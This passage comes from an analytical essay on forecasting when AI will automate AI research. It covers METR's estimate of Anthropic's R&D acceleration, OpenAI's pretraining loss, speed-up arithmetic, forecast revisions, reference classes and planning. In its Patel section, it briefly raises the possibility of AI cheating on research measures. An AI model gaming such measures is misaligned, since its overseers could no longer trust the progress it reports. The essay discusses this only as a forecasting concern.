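| Share that can't be hurried | Rest goes 2 times as fast | 10 times as fast | Infinitely fast |
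|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| 25% | 0.625 | 0.325 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

Once AI is fast, f matters much more than r. Writing software may belong near the top of the table, and building a power station near the bottom. Nobody knows f for an unseen obstacle, but it is probably higher than average, because AI will first clear the obstacles it can speed up, and those that remain will tend to be the ones it can't.

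The research speed-up is how many times faster AI progress runs because AI does part of the research. It already includes the time researchers spend waiting, so using it as r in this formula would count the waiting twice. If the research speed-up is 1.7 and f is 25%, then r, the speed-up of the part that AI can hurry, is about 2.2.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed attempt to measure the effect is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, studied Anthropic's internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and AI use. They also interviewed about 15 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that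 they did not ask to try the unreleased models.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This conclusion applies only to well-specified tasks. The test scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number.

| Basis | Pace, as a multiple of the earlier rate |
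|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other ways of analysing it | 1.1–2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

The interval in the first row is too narrow, because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Most of the other methods fitted the data about equally well. METR says the figure of 1.4 may be lower because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to tests less than its rivals do.

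METR guesses AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors probably mattered in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the causes. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to code and now try far more ideas, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

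Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including details of bottlenecks. It said the details could help other developers go faster. This is a serious weakness, though there is little sign that Anthropic was exaggerating its speed. In August the company said publicly that AI had not yet doubled its pace of progress. According to Brinsa, it privately estimated a speedup of just under two times and thought more than two times was plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judges it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

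### Was AI the cause?

The 80% is the least certain of METR's main figures, and there is a good rival explanation. In a comment added to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* after METR's report, nostalgebraist (2024) points out that OpenAI's scores on the public index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem before answering. Coding agents were then too weak to have caused the change. Anthropic's scores made a similar jump in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic's acceleration could come from the same improvement in training, made about a year later. If so, the gain was a one-off, and there is no reason to expect it to keep growing.

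This explanation fits the public scores well, and it would help to explain why the acceleration looks smaller when METR includes other developers. METR saw evidence that might rule it out, but can't publish it. A cautious forecaster should therefore use a range for the research speed-up. Treating 80% of the acceleration as due to AI gives:

2^0.8 ≈ 1.7

1.4^0.8 ≈ 1.3

The first figure matches the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues derived from METR's report. The second uses the pace with all developers included.

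### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Evidence from a second company would help. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported the loss of OpenAI's models on a sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a METR analysis, fitted two straight lines to these losses, leaving out an internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

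The loss is the logarithm of perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity used to fall by about 2% a year and now falls by about 14% a year.

This doesn't mean that AI has made OpenAI's research seven times as fast, because the early pace was unusually slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they came out almost three years apart. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, described the company's model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming together at once. Clearing a backlog of human ideas would produce a steep line even without AI's help. Mowshowitz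 also reports that Ord worries the bend may come from how OpenAI measured, and that OpenAI admits its sample of unseen text is small.

Loss also misses a lot of progress. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in December and pointed out that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Among models that anyone can download, *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) found that scores at a given loss rose about half as fast as the best scores overall.

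Broad capability scores for OpenAI's models don't show the same sharp bend as the loss data. METR researchers have hypothesized that this is because models differ in how well they use extra output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). For now, the loss data are good evidence that pretraining is improving quickly again, but weak evidence about the research speed-up.

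### How fast are the researchers?

If AI has doubled a company's pace, it must have made its researchers much more than twice as fast. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) calculates how much faster in three steps.

Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power for training. Growth in computing power has not sped up, so algorithms must account for all of the acceleration. If each source used to contribute one unit of progress a year, doubling the total from two units to four means that algorithms now contribute three units, three times as much as before. If computing used to contribute only a third of the total, the multiple is 2.5. Cotra widens the range to 2–3 because the size of the acceleration, and AI's share of it, are uncertain.

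Finding better algorithms in turn takes both researchers' time and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model where the two are equally important, the rate of discovery is proportional to:

√(labour × computing)

With computing unchanged, doubling the rate takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.

The last step accounts for easy ideas running out sooner when research goes faster. Keeping up the new pace then takes more labour each month, so the current figure must be higher than 4–9. Cotra's rough estimate is 10, as if each researcher had ten days for every day that passes outside. This is more valuable than hiring ten times as many people, who would have to coordinate with one another.

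The estimate is close to the speedup of about 12 times that Anthropic's staff report from the best internal model. However, those reports are emoji votes in informal polls, and METR gives them very little weight. Earlier estimates were much lower. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called even a fourfold gain very unlikely. In July, Kwa (2026), writing for METR, considered Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Assuming the new code was as useful as the old, Kwa concluded that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output.

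That assumption is doubtful. If half of a researcher's job isn't coding, and each project needs fixed amounts of both kinds of work, even instant coding could only double the number of projects. A commenter on Kwa's note observed that it could also only double the amount of useful code. Since the amount of code rose eightfold, either researchers can use extra code to save on other work, or much of the extra code adds little.

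The same question applies to computing for experiments, and the answer matters a great deal for what happens next. Suppose that staff really are 12 times as fast and that algorithms are improving 2.5 times as fast. In the formula with f and r, this means that about 35% of the work can't be hurried:

0.35 + 0.65 ÷ 12 ≈ 0.40 = 1 ÷ 2.5

Even infinitely fast researchers could then raise the pace only from 2.5 to about 2.9. In Cotra's model, extra labour can partly make up for scarce chips, perhaps because researchers with more time design cheaper experiments. Making researchers ten times faster again would multiply the pace by √10, or about 3.2. The same figures could describe a company that has nearly reached its limit or one that is about to triple its pace.

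Cotra thinks that the gains could compound, as better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Compounding also makes waiting a larger share of the time that remains. For example, an obstacle might require six years of work that AI can speed up and two years of waiting that it can't. If AI always does the work at twice the original speed, the total is five years. If it starts at twice the original speed and the speed doubles every year, the work takes about 1.6 years and the total falls to 3.6, more than half of which is waiting.

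### A forecast overturned in three months

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project had barely changed its forecast dates. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone in the group, gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. METR then reported a large research speed-up. In even the group's most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been under 4%.

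The group had built its model around AI speeding up research, but had not expected so large an effect so early. Others also underestimated it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Mowshowitz was less surprised, partly because Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 about six weeks before METR's report.

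Lifland and colleagues then made new forecasts in several ways.

| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much of its research Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each extra point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
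| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of the old model that match METR's estimate | Median February 2027 |

The first method is the most persuasive because it gives a date of 2027 assuming only that AI keeps improving at the recent pace, with no further acceleration. The agreement between the rows is weaker evidence than it looks, since most rely on Anthropic's data or METR's interpretation of it. If nostalgebraist is right about the cause of the jump, several of the dates are too early.

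The last method has a different problem because it keeps only runs that were very unlikely under the model and assumes that the model is otherwise correct. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 moved the date later.

A surprise of this size should make a forecaster doubt the model as well as change its inputs. Suppose someone had been 80% confident in the model, and that under the alternative, the speed-up had a 30% chance instead of 4%. Their confidence in the model should fall to:

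(0.8 × 0.04) ÷ (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.30) ≈ 35%

Lifland and colleagues did look for what had gone wrong in the model, but reached no firm conclusion.

### When a search finds no bottleneck

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, and no strongly diminishing returns. How much should these findings change a forecast?

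It depends on how likely the search was to find a bottleneck if there was one. Consider 100 cases like this one, and suppose that half of them have a serious bottleneck ahead. If a search like METR's catches 40% of bottlenecks, it finds 20 and misses 30. That leaves 80 cases in which the search found nothing, and 30 of them have a bottleneck anyway:

30 ÷ 80 = 37.5%

The chance of a bottleneck has fallen from 50% to 37.5%, so one is still quite possible. If the search had been expected to catch 90% of bottlenecks, the chance would have fallen to 9%, and if only 10%, to 47%.

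Nobody knows the real detection rate, but it was probably modest. METR spent 11 weeks at one company and looked mainly at tasks with clear answers. Even a thorough search would have missed bottlenecks that appear only after others are removed. For example, if experiments take a week to code and a day to run, nobody complains about the run. When AI cuts the coding to an hour, the queue for chips becomes the main problem.

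The effect on the date is usually small too. If a bottleneck would make the wait 6 years instead of 2, the average wait falls from 4 years to 3.5. A second, independent search with the same detection rate that also found no bottleneck would cut the chance of one further, to about 26%. But the second search would add very little if it relied on interviews with the same people about the same research.

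### Patel's change of mind

Earlier in 2026, Patel thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. For about a year and a half, he had argued that AI models lack basic learning abilities, which limits their usefulness at work. A new video editor improves over the months by learning what the boss likes, but current models don't learn on the job this way. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he still says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor.

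Patel no longer thinks this obstacle will last. He now thinks that AI can automate AI research without these abilities, and that automated research will then produce them. AI has improved fastest where a computer can check the results, and he argues that much of AI research can be checked this way. A company can measure a new model's loss, for example, or how quickly the model masters a video game it has never seen. Improvements in one area also tend to carry over to others. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for translation, and it turned out to work for almost everything. Patel therefore expects automated research to make as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

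Patel's main evidence comes from mathematics. Ord has argued that AI can prove theorems but has shown little sign of asking deep questions or opening up new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium problem without doing either. He thinks this weakness matters even less in AI research, where companies want methods that work and care little whether anyone understands them. He also cites Anthropic's estimate that Claude "leads" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% six months earlier.

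One of Patel's examples is less convincing. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas told him that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier, because the main ideas already existed. Patel takes this as a sign that persistently searching known ideas can produce major advances. But most inventions look like combinations of available parts in hindsight. The example doesn't show how many useless combinations an AI would have had to test first, or what the tests would have cost.

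Cindy Wu objected that most of the work is defining a measure that AI can't cheat on. Patel's answer is strong when the measure is loss, since predicting unseen text is hard to fake, but loss misses much of what makes models useful. A test of learning new video games comes closer to measuring the missing ability, but it would be easier to cheat on because developers could train a model on thousands of similar games.

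### Lambert and Erdil on the limits

Lambert (2026) agrees with much of this in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*. He expects AI to be better than any human at programming large groups of chips within a few years. He also thinks it reasonable to expect AI to automate research into the architecture and training data of the current kind of model within two or three years. But he doesn't expect this to make the models very different in nature.

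One reason is that much of the work AI can speed up is aimed at efficiency, such as producing answers more cheaply, and efficiency has a ceiling because software can't get more out of a chip than the chip can do. Lambert thinks that companies will get the easy gains in a few years, after which further large gains will depend on designing chips and models together, which takes longer. Another reason is that when anyone can build an experiment quickly, progress is limited by the supply of good ideas. In the formula, engineering gets a very high r, but finding ideas stays in f.

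Lambert thinks learning on the job needs an idea that AI can't find by testing many small changes, and Patel disagrees. Redwood's experiments support Lambert, because AI was poor at choosing which ideas to pursue. But the speed of the mathematical results supports Patel, because the need for original insight had seemed to be a similar obstacle in mathematics.

Erdil's doubts are about computing and data. He told Patel that he disagrees with Kokotajlo mainly about a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves AI research so much that a company makes perhaps ten years of progress in six months, with a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. Kokotajlo thinks this is much more likely than Erdil does, and expects AI to stop needing so much data fairly quickly once it has automated the research.

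The data argument is strongest for work that leaves few records. An AI can write its own programming exercises and check the answers, but it can't work out by thinking how nurses on a particular ward divide up a night shift. Patel's reply relies on a study he paid for, in which a Princeton student compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. Most of the improvement in the data came from filtering text and generating new text, which AI researchers can do without expertise in other fields. This is good evidence that AI could improve pretraining data, but little evidence that it could learn how the nurses divide up their shifts, which was never in the data. The need for real-world data may therefore slow the spread of AI through the economy more than it slows AI research.

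Even Erdil predicts that AI in 2027 will be able to beat any game on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games, and control a robot folding laundry at roughly human speed. Beating these games would be some evidence for Patel's view, particularly if the AI had not practised them.

### Will better AI outrun diminishing returns?

Even if chips and data don't stop the feedback, it fades if each improvement is much harder to find than the last. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a common way to estimate this, which is to divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. In a simple model, research speeds up without extra chips if the ratio is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

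To see why, imagine that AI does all the research and that its algorithms become twice as efficient. The same chips can now run twice as many AI researchers. But the next doubling is harder, and finding it in the same time takes more of them:

Ratio of 1.2: 2^(1 ÷ 1.2) ≈ 1.8 times as many

Ratio of 0.7: 2^(1 ÷ 0.7) ≈ 2.7 times as many

In the first case, twice as many researchers are enough, so the next doubling comes sooner. In the second case, they aren't enough, so the next doubling comes later.

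Past data may make the ratio look too high. Some algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones. Companies were increasing their computing power while they measured these gains, but during a software-only singularity it would stay roughly fixed. In Davidson's invented example, a year's new algorithms appear to give a threefold gain when the company tests them on its new, larger computers, but a 2.5-fold gain at the previous year's scale. He thinks this bias is small, because companies probably compare models every few months and computing power doesn't grow much in that time.

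Chips for experiments could matter as much as labour, as they do in Cotra's model. Twice as many AI researchers with the same chips would then do only √2, or about 1.4, times as much research, and the ratio would have to be above 2 for progress to keep speeding up. That threshold is probably too high, because better algorithms also let many experiments run on less compute, and later AI researchers would be more capable as well as more numerous. Davidson wants AI companies to publish the measurements that would show which side of the threshold they are on.

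## Assembling a forecast and checking someone else's

The same steps, taken in order, produce a complete forecast. The example here is a forecast of when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive, starting from December 2026. Its inputs are invented, so its dates only illustrate the method.

### One forecast from start to finish

The forecaster estimates that the visible obstacles will take two years at today's pace. For unseen obstacles, the forecaster allows an average of 1.5, each costing an average of two years at the pace of research before AI began to help. A quarter of the work on each obstacle can't be hurried, and AI makes the rest go twice as fast. An average obstacle then costs:

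2 × (0.25 + 0.75 ÷ 2) = 1.25 years

That is a research speed-up of 1.6, close to the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues derived from METR's report. The visible work still takes two years, because today's pace already includes AI's help.

AI's help leaves the probabilities unchanged but moves them to earlier dates. For example, the 51% chance of arrival within four years allowed for two years of delay. With AI's help, that delay shrinks to 1.25 years, so there is a 51% chance of arrival within 3.25 years.

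| Wait | Date | Chance that the milestone has arrived |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years (no delay) | End of 2028 | 22% |
| 3.25 years | Early 2030 | 51% |
| 7 years | End of 2033 | 91% |

The median wait is 3.2 years, and the 80% interval runs from two years to just under seven.

So far the forecast rules out any date before the end of 2028, which is unreasonable after the mathematical results of 2026. If the forecaster adds a 20% chance that an unexpected idea cuts the visible work to six months, the chance of arrival before the end of 2028 rises from zero to 11%, and the median wait falls to 2.9 years. The late end of the forecast moves by only a few months.

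The example also holds AI's help with research constant. If AI gets better at research during the period, the later dates in the table are too late.

### What moves the median and what moves the tail

The next table varies two of the inputs and keeps the visible work at two years. Each cell gives the median wait in years, with the 90th percentile in brackets.

| Average number of unseen obstacles | AI doesn't shorten delays | AI does its share 2 times as fast | 10 times as fast |
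|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 (5.5) | 2.0 (4.2) | 2.0 (3.1) |
| 1.5 | 3.9 (9.7) | 3.2 (6.8) | 2.6 (4.5) |
| 4 | 9.0 (17.7) | 6.4 (11.8) | 4.3 (7.1) |

The average number of obstacles affects the median more than AI's effect on research speed does. If AI doubles the speed of research, going from an average of 0.5 obstacles to 4 adds 4.4 years to the median. With an average of 1.5 obstacles, going from no speedup to a tenfold speedup takes only 1.3 years off the median but more than five years off the late end of the forecast. AI can shorten only the delays that occur, and the longest waits contain the most delay. With an average of 0.5 obstacles, there is a 61% chance of no delay, so faster research doesn't change the median.

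The share of work that can't be sped up matters more as AI gets faster. With 1.5 obstacles and a tenfold speedup from AI, raising that share from a quarter to a half moves the late end of the forecast from 4.5 years to 6.2.

A forecaster who is unsure about the average of 1.5 should also widen the range. If AI works twice as fast, applying the exponential spread from the earlier example lowers the median wait from 3.2 years to 2.6 but raises the chance of waiting more than ten years from 2% to about 5%.

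### Which past cases resemble AI

Reference classes are the main evidence for how much delay to expect, and they disagree.

| Past cases | Slip factor | Based on | What was late or early | Mostly physical work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways | 1.2 (median) | Official schedule | One project | Yes |
| IT systems | 1.0 (median), 1.6 (80th percentile) | Official schedule | One project | No |
| 1950s weapons | 1.5 (average) | Official schedule | One project | Yes |
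| Ignition at the National Ignition Facility | Nearly 4 | Official schedule | One project | Yes |
| Self-driving cars | From about 1 to at least 5 | Forecasts | Several competing companies | Partly |
| AI progress against the AI 2027 scenario | 1.1–1.4 | Forecast | Several competing companies | No |
| AI solving a famous mathematical problem | About 0.06 | Forecast | Several competing companies | No |

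AI has no official schedule, but a forecaster can use a company's public target as the planned date. Todd's rule of thumb for such targets is a slip factor of 1 to 3. Without a target, a forecaster can use a yearly chance of success.

The records of single projects are too pessimistic for a race between companies, unless they all lack the same idea.

The difference between physical and digital work is the most useful of these features because a forecaster can apply it to each obstacle separately. For example, a forecaster can use construction records to estimate the time needed for power stations and robots, and AI's recent record to estimate the time needed for software.

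Whether a technology helps to build itself may matter more than anything in the table, but there is almost no data on it. AI is the only entry that helps much in building itself, and its record of large effects is about a year long.

### Reference class tennis

Some people think the choice of reference class decides the answer in advance. Yudkowsky calls the resulting arguments "reference class tennis" in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, where three people each put self-improving AI in a different class.

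One commenter classed the arrival of transformative AI with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which the commenter said had never come true. Hanson classed it with the few times growth suddenly sped up. Human hunters doubled their numbers about every 230,000 years and farmers about every 860 years, while the modern economy doubles about every 15 years. Extending the pattern, Hanson expected the economy to double every one or two weeks after the next speedup. If he had to choose a class, Yudkowsky would pick the origin of life and the arrival of human design, where anyone who expected things to continue roughly as before would have been badly wrong.

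Yudkowsky accepts the outside view for homework because each essay is much like the last, so a student's past delays are a good guide to future ones. He thinks nothing in history resembles self-improving AI closely enough to guide a forecast in the same way, and he prefers to reason about causes, even if that produces only vague predictions.

Hanson and Yudkowsky had been arguing about this since at least 2005. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Hanson (2005) suggested collecting past predictions of events that the forecaster had called unprecedented, then counting how many came true and how long they took. Yudkowsky replied in the same piece that people can't make up a reference class when no obvious one exists and then call the result an outside view.

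Hanson's class would be a reasonable starting point for someone who knew nothing else about AI. But it would have produced the same estimate in 1990 as in 2026, so it would need a large correction for what AI can now do. Yudkowsky's approach gives only vague predictions, and someone deciding whether to start a five-year project needs probabilities and dates.

In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, Hanson objected that he wasn't trying to end the discussion. He sees the inside and outside views as the ends of a continuum, and asks how reliable each set of concepts was when people used it before. That test is fair, and it applies equally to "self-improvement" and "growth".

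Part of the dispute is about the phrase "outside view", which Kokotajlo recommends dropping in *Taboo “Outside View”* because people use it for too many things. The 133 railway schedules form a true reference class, but four episodes of faster growth are closer to an analogy, which can't show how often exceptions occur.

### Mixing classes

When no reference class fits, a forecaster can use several. *Multitudinous outside views*, an essay by a forecaster with a tournament record, shows how much the classes can differ even on ordinary questions. To estimate how long Kim Jong Un will live, a forecaster could use North Korean men, whose life expectancy is 68, or his close relatives who died at 46, 70 and 82. Dictators of small nuclear powers would be the most relevant class, but it has hardly any members.

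The forecaster gives each class a weight and takes the weighted average of the probabilities. In this invented example, the weights reflect how closely each class seems to match the AI milestone.

| Class | Weight | Arrival within 2 years | Within 5 years | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent AI milestones | 50% | 50% | 85% | 99% |
| Weapons and spacecraft | 30% | 10% | 60% | 95% |
| Fusion | 20% | 1% | 5% | 50% |
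| **Mixture** | | **28%** | **62%** | **88%** |

Of the 12% chance of waiting more than 20 years, 10 percentage points come from the fusion class, which has the smallest weight. Averaging the three classes' median dates would hide this. The weights should also change as time passes without the milestone. After five years, Bayes' rule raises the weight on fusion from 20% to 49% and lowers the weight on recent AI milestones to 19%.

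Weapons and spacecraft share one row because both records cover government programmes developing new hardware, and giving each full weight would count much the same evidence twice. One commenter on the essay makes a similar point about overlapping classes. Another notes that nobody can list every possible class, so forecasters should widen the final range to allow for the ones they didn't think of.

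The essay expresses doubt that better weights are the answer and suggests that understanding causes helps more. A forecaster who knows that share prices move roughly at random, for example, can look at how much similar shares fluctuate. For AI, it helps to know whether overcoming an obstacle requires money, a new idea or a building site. This is a sensible compromise between Hanson and Yudkowsky, because forecasters use causal reasoning to choose the relevant records and then take their numbers from those records.

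### Counting the same delay twice

Suppose a test score has doubled 12 times in the past 48 months, and researchers lost 12 of those months to obstacles that nobody had expected. The milestone is six doublings away. There are two correct ways to estimate the wait:

Extending the whole trend: 6 × 4 = 24 months

Adding the delays separately: 6 × 3 + 6 = 24 months

A forecaster who extends the four-month trend and then adds six months for surprises gets 30 months and has counted the delays twice.

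The worked forecast could contain this mistake. If the estimate of two years of visible work came from extending a trend, that estimate already includes some ordinary surprises, so 1.5 further obstacles is probably too many. Using 0.5 instead lowers the median wait from 3.2 years to 2.

The same applies to the worry that ideas are getting harder to find. Cotra explains that this was happening all along, but AI companies kept hiring researchers and buying computing power, which roughly made up for it. Anyone who extends the old trend and then adds a delay for harder ideas is therefore counting that difficulty twice.

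An extra allowance is still justified in several situations:

- Whatever kept the trend going may run out. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and in the number of human researchers to slow, which would slow progress before counting AI's own contribution. AI's help has since replaced some of that lost growth, so this allowance should now be smaller.
- The trend may continue without reaching the milestone. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, nobody knows what length of task an AI must handle before it can automate a company's coding, or whether any finite length would be enough.
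- The remaining work may be of a new kind. Scores on software tests contain no delays from building robots or power stations.
- The trend may be too short. Anthropic's faster pace had lasted about a year when METR measured it. If serious obstacles turn up once every three years on average, a year has about a 72% chance of containing none.

### Five questions for a published forecast

A reader can check most forecasts with a few questions:

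- What exactly is supposed to arrive?
- How much does the forecast allow for unseen obstacles, and why that much?
- How late could the milestone be?
- What does the forecast assume will not happen?
- What would change the forecaster's mind?

The November 2026 update by Lifland and colleagues does well on the first question because it defines both a superhuman AI researcher and AI that can automate all white-collar work. Neither is transformative AI, so a reader interested in the economy has to add the time between these milestones and transformative AI. Mowshowitz lists six events that people might mean by a timeline, including an AI with some particular ability, some effect on the physical world, and the point after which human decisions no longer matter. Two people who agree on when one of these events will happen can still disagree by years about another.

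The allowance for unseen obstacles is harder to find. Several of the group's methods extend recent trends, so they allow only for whatever delay those short trends contain. The estimate also relies heavily on METR's report. METR says that much of the evidence it couldn't publish had more than one plausible interpretation, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain how to read it.

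The group's headline figures extend only through the end of 2027. Readers making plans also need a late date, such as the one by which the forecaster thinks the milestone is 90% likely to have happened.

The forecast assumes that nobody substantially and deliberately slows development, but in the same update the group calls for exactly that. Mowshowitz also thinks companies or governments might act together to limit the pace. Suppose a reader accepts a 60% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 without a slowdown, and sees a 25% chance of a slowdown strong enough to prevent it. The overall chance is:

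0.75 × 60% = 45%

On the last question, Kokotajlo and colleagues have a good record, because they revise their dates regularly and give reasons. They moved their dates later in December 2025, then in their first update of 2026 moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Revisions in both directions are reassuring, since a forecaster who always moves the same way is probably reacting too slowly. Mowshowitz thinks many of November's revisions were slow reactions of this kind, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing a fast pace.

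It would help to know in advance what would count against the forecast. The method based on research taste gives July or September 2027. If AI is still much worse than leading researchers at choosing experiments in mid-2027, that forecast is in serious doubt.

### Planning for a broad range of dates

Even a forecast that passes these checks leaves a wide range of possible dates. In the essay for Forethought, Ord argues that most people should stop trying to decide whether timelines are short or long and should plan for the whole range.

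His first reason is that well-informed people disagree. Giving a narrow range implies that people who disagree are very unlikely to have seen something the forecaster missed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also concludes that existing forecasts support a wide range of dates. One of its examples is Cotra's detailed 2020 forecast, which had a median of 2052 for transformative AI. By April 2026, Cotra expected that within about five years AI would need no human help with AI research. That milestone is narrower than transformative AI, but the gap between the dates is large enough to suggest that careful forecasts can change a lot in a few years.

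Ord's other reason is that the forecasters are unsure. He divides Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast by American presidential terms. This gives a 28% chance of arrival in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after, and 24% later. A government that prepared only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong one.

He warns ministers against picking whichever credible date is most convenient, like a mayor who ignores a 20% chance that the local volcano will erupt next year because it probably won't. He also warns them against waiting for this uncertainty to clear, which probably won't happen until it is too late to do much.

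Ord wants governments, academics and civil society to prepare more for early arrival, when the world would be least ready. He thinks people who already work on AI risk may be concentrating too much on early arrival. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, different companies may lead, China may make its own advanced chips, and public opinion may have changed completely. A plan built around today's companies and politicians could be useless, while a new research field or a well-trained group of students could be very valuable.

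His example is a book, which takes about five years to have a real effect. Ord gave transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within that time, so a book would keep about 80% of its expected value. It would be worth writing if it were at least 1.25 times as valuable as something that pays off at once:

1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25

This depends heavily on the forecast. In the worked example, the milestone has a 77% chance of arriving within five years. If a project became worthless when the milestone arrived, it would keep only 23% of its expected value, so it would have to be more than four times as valuable as the quick alternative to be the better choice. Ord wrote before METR's report, and anyone whose forecast has moved much earlier since then should set a higher bar for long projects than he did.

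Critics of the essay agree that the range is broad but think most people should still prepare mainly for early arrival. They argue that the risks are greater if AI comes early and fewer people are prepared for it, so each person's work makes more difference. They also think work aimed at early arrival is usually still useful if AI comes late, while the reverse is less often true.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) had already answered part of this objection. With more time, people can raise money, train researchers and understand the problem better. Forethought estimates that, if people keep control of AI, the future would be 30–50% more valuable if AI research becomes fully automated by 2035 than if it does so by 2027. If the two dates were equally likely, someone would therefore need to reduce the risk of AI takeover at least 1.3 to 1.5 times as much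 in the 2027 case to justify focusing on it. Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start now may well meet that condition. Donors probably don't, because new projects need time to use large sums well. The percentages are rough judgements about the value of whole futures, so they are less useful than the distinction between researchers and donors.

Another objection, from a commenter on the Forethought essay, is that Ord's examples of transformative change could arrive years apart and need separate forecasts. The examples include AI that could take over the world, AI that leaves half of people permanently unemployable, and AI that doubles the rate of technological progress. Ord's defence is that even with a more precise milestone, such as automating 99% of remote jobs, people would still have to work out how it relates to the deadline they care about. But a planner can often choose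 a suitable milestone. Someone retraining workers needs a date for job losses, and someone securing AI companies against theft needs a date for automated research, which could come much earlier.

Mowshowitz expects AI to advance much sooner than Ord does, but reaches a similar conclusion about planning. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or has no fallback in case the crucial events come later.
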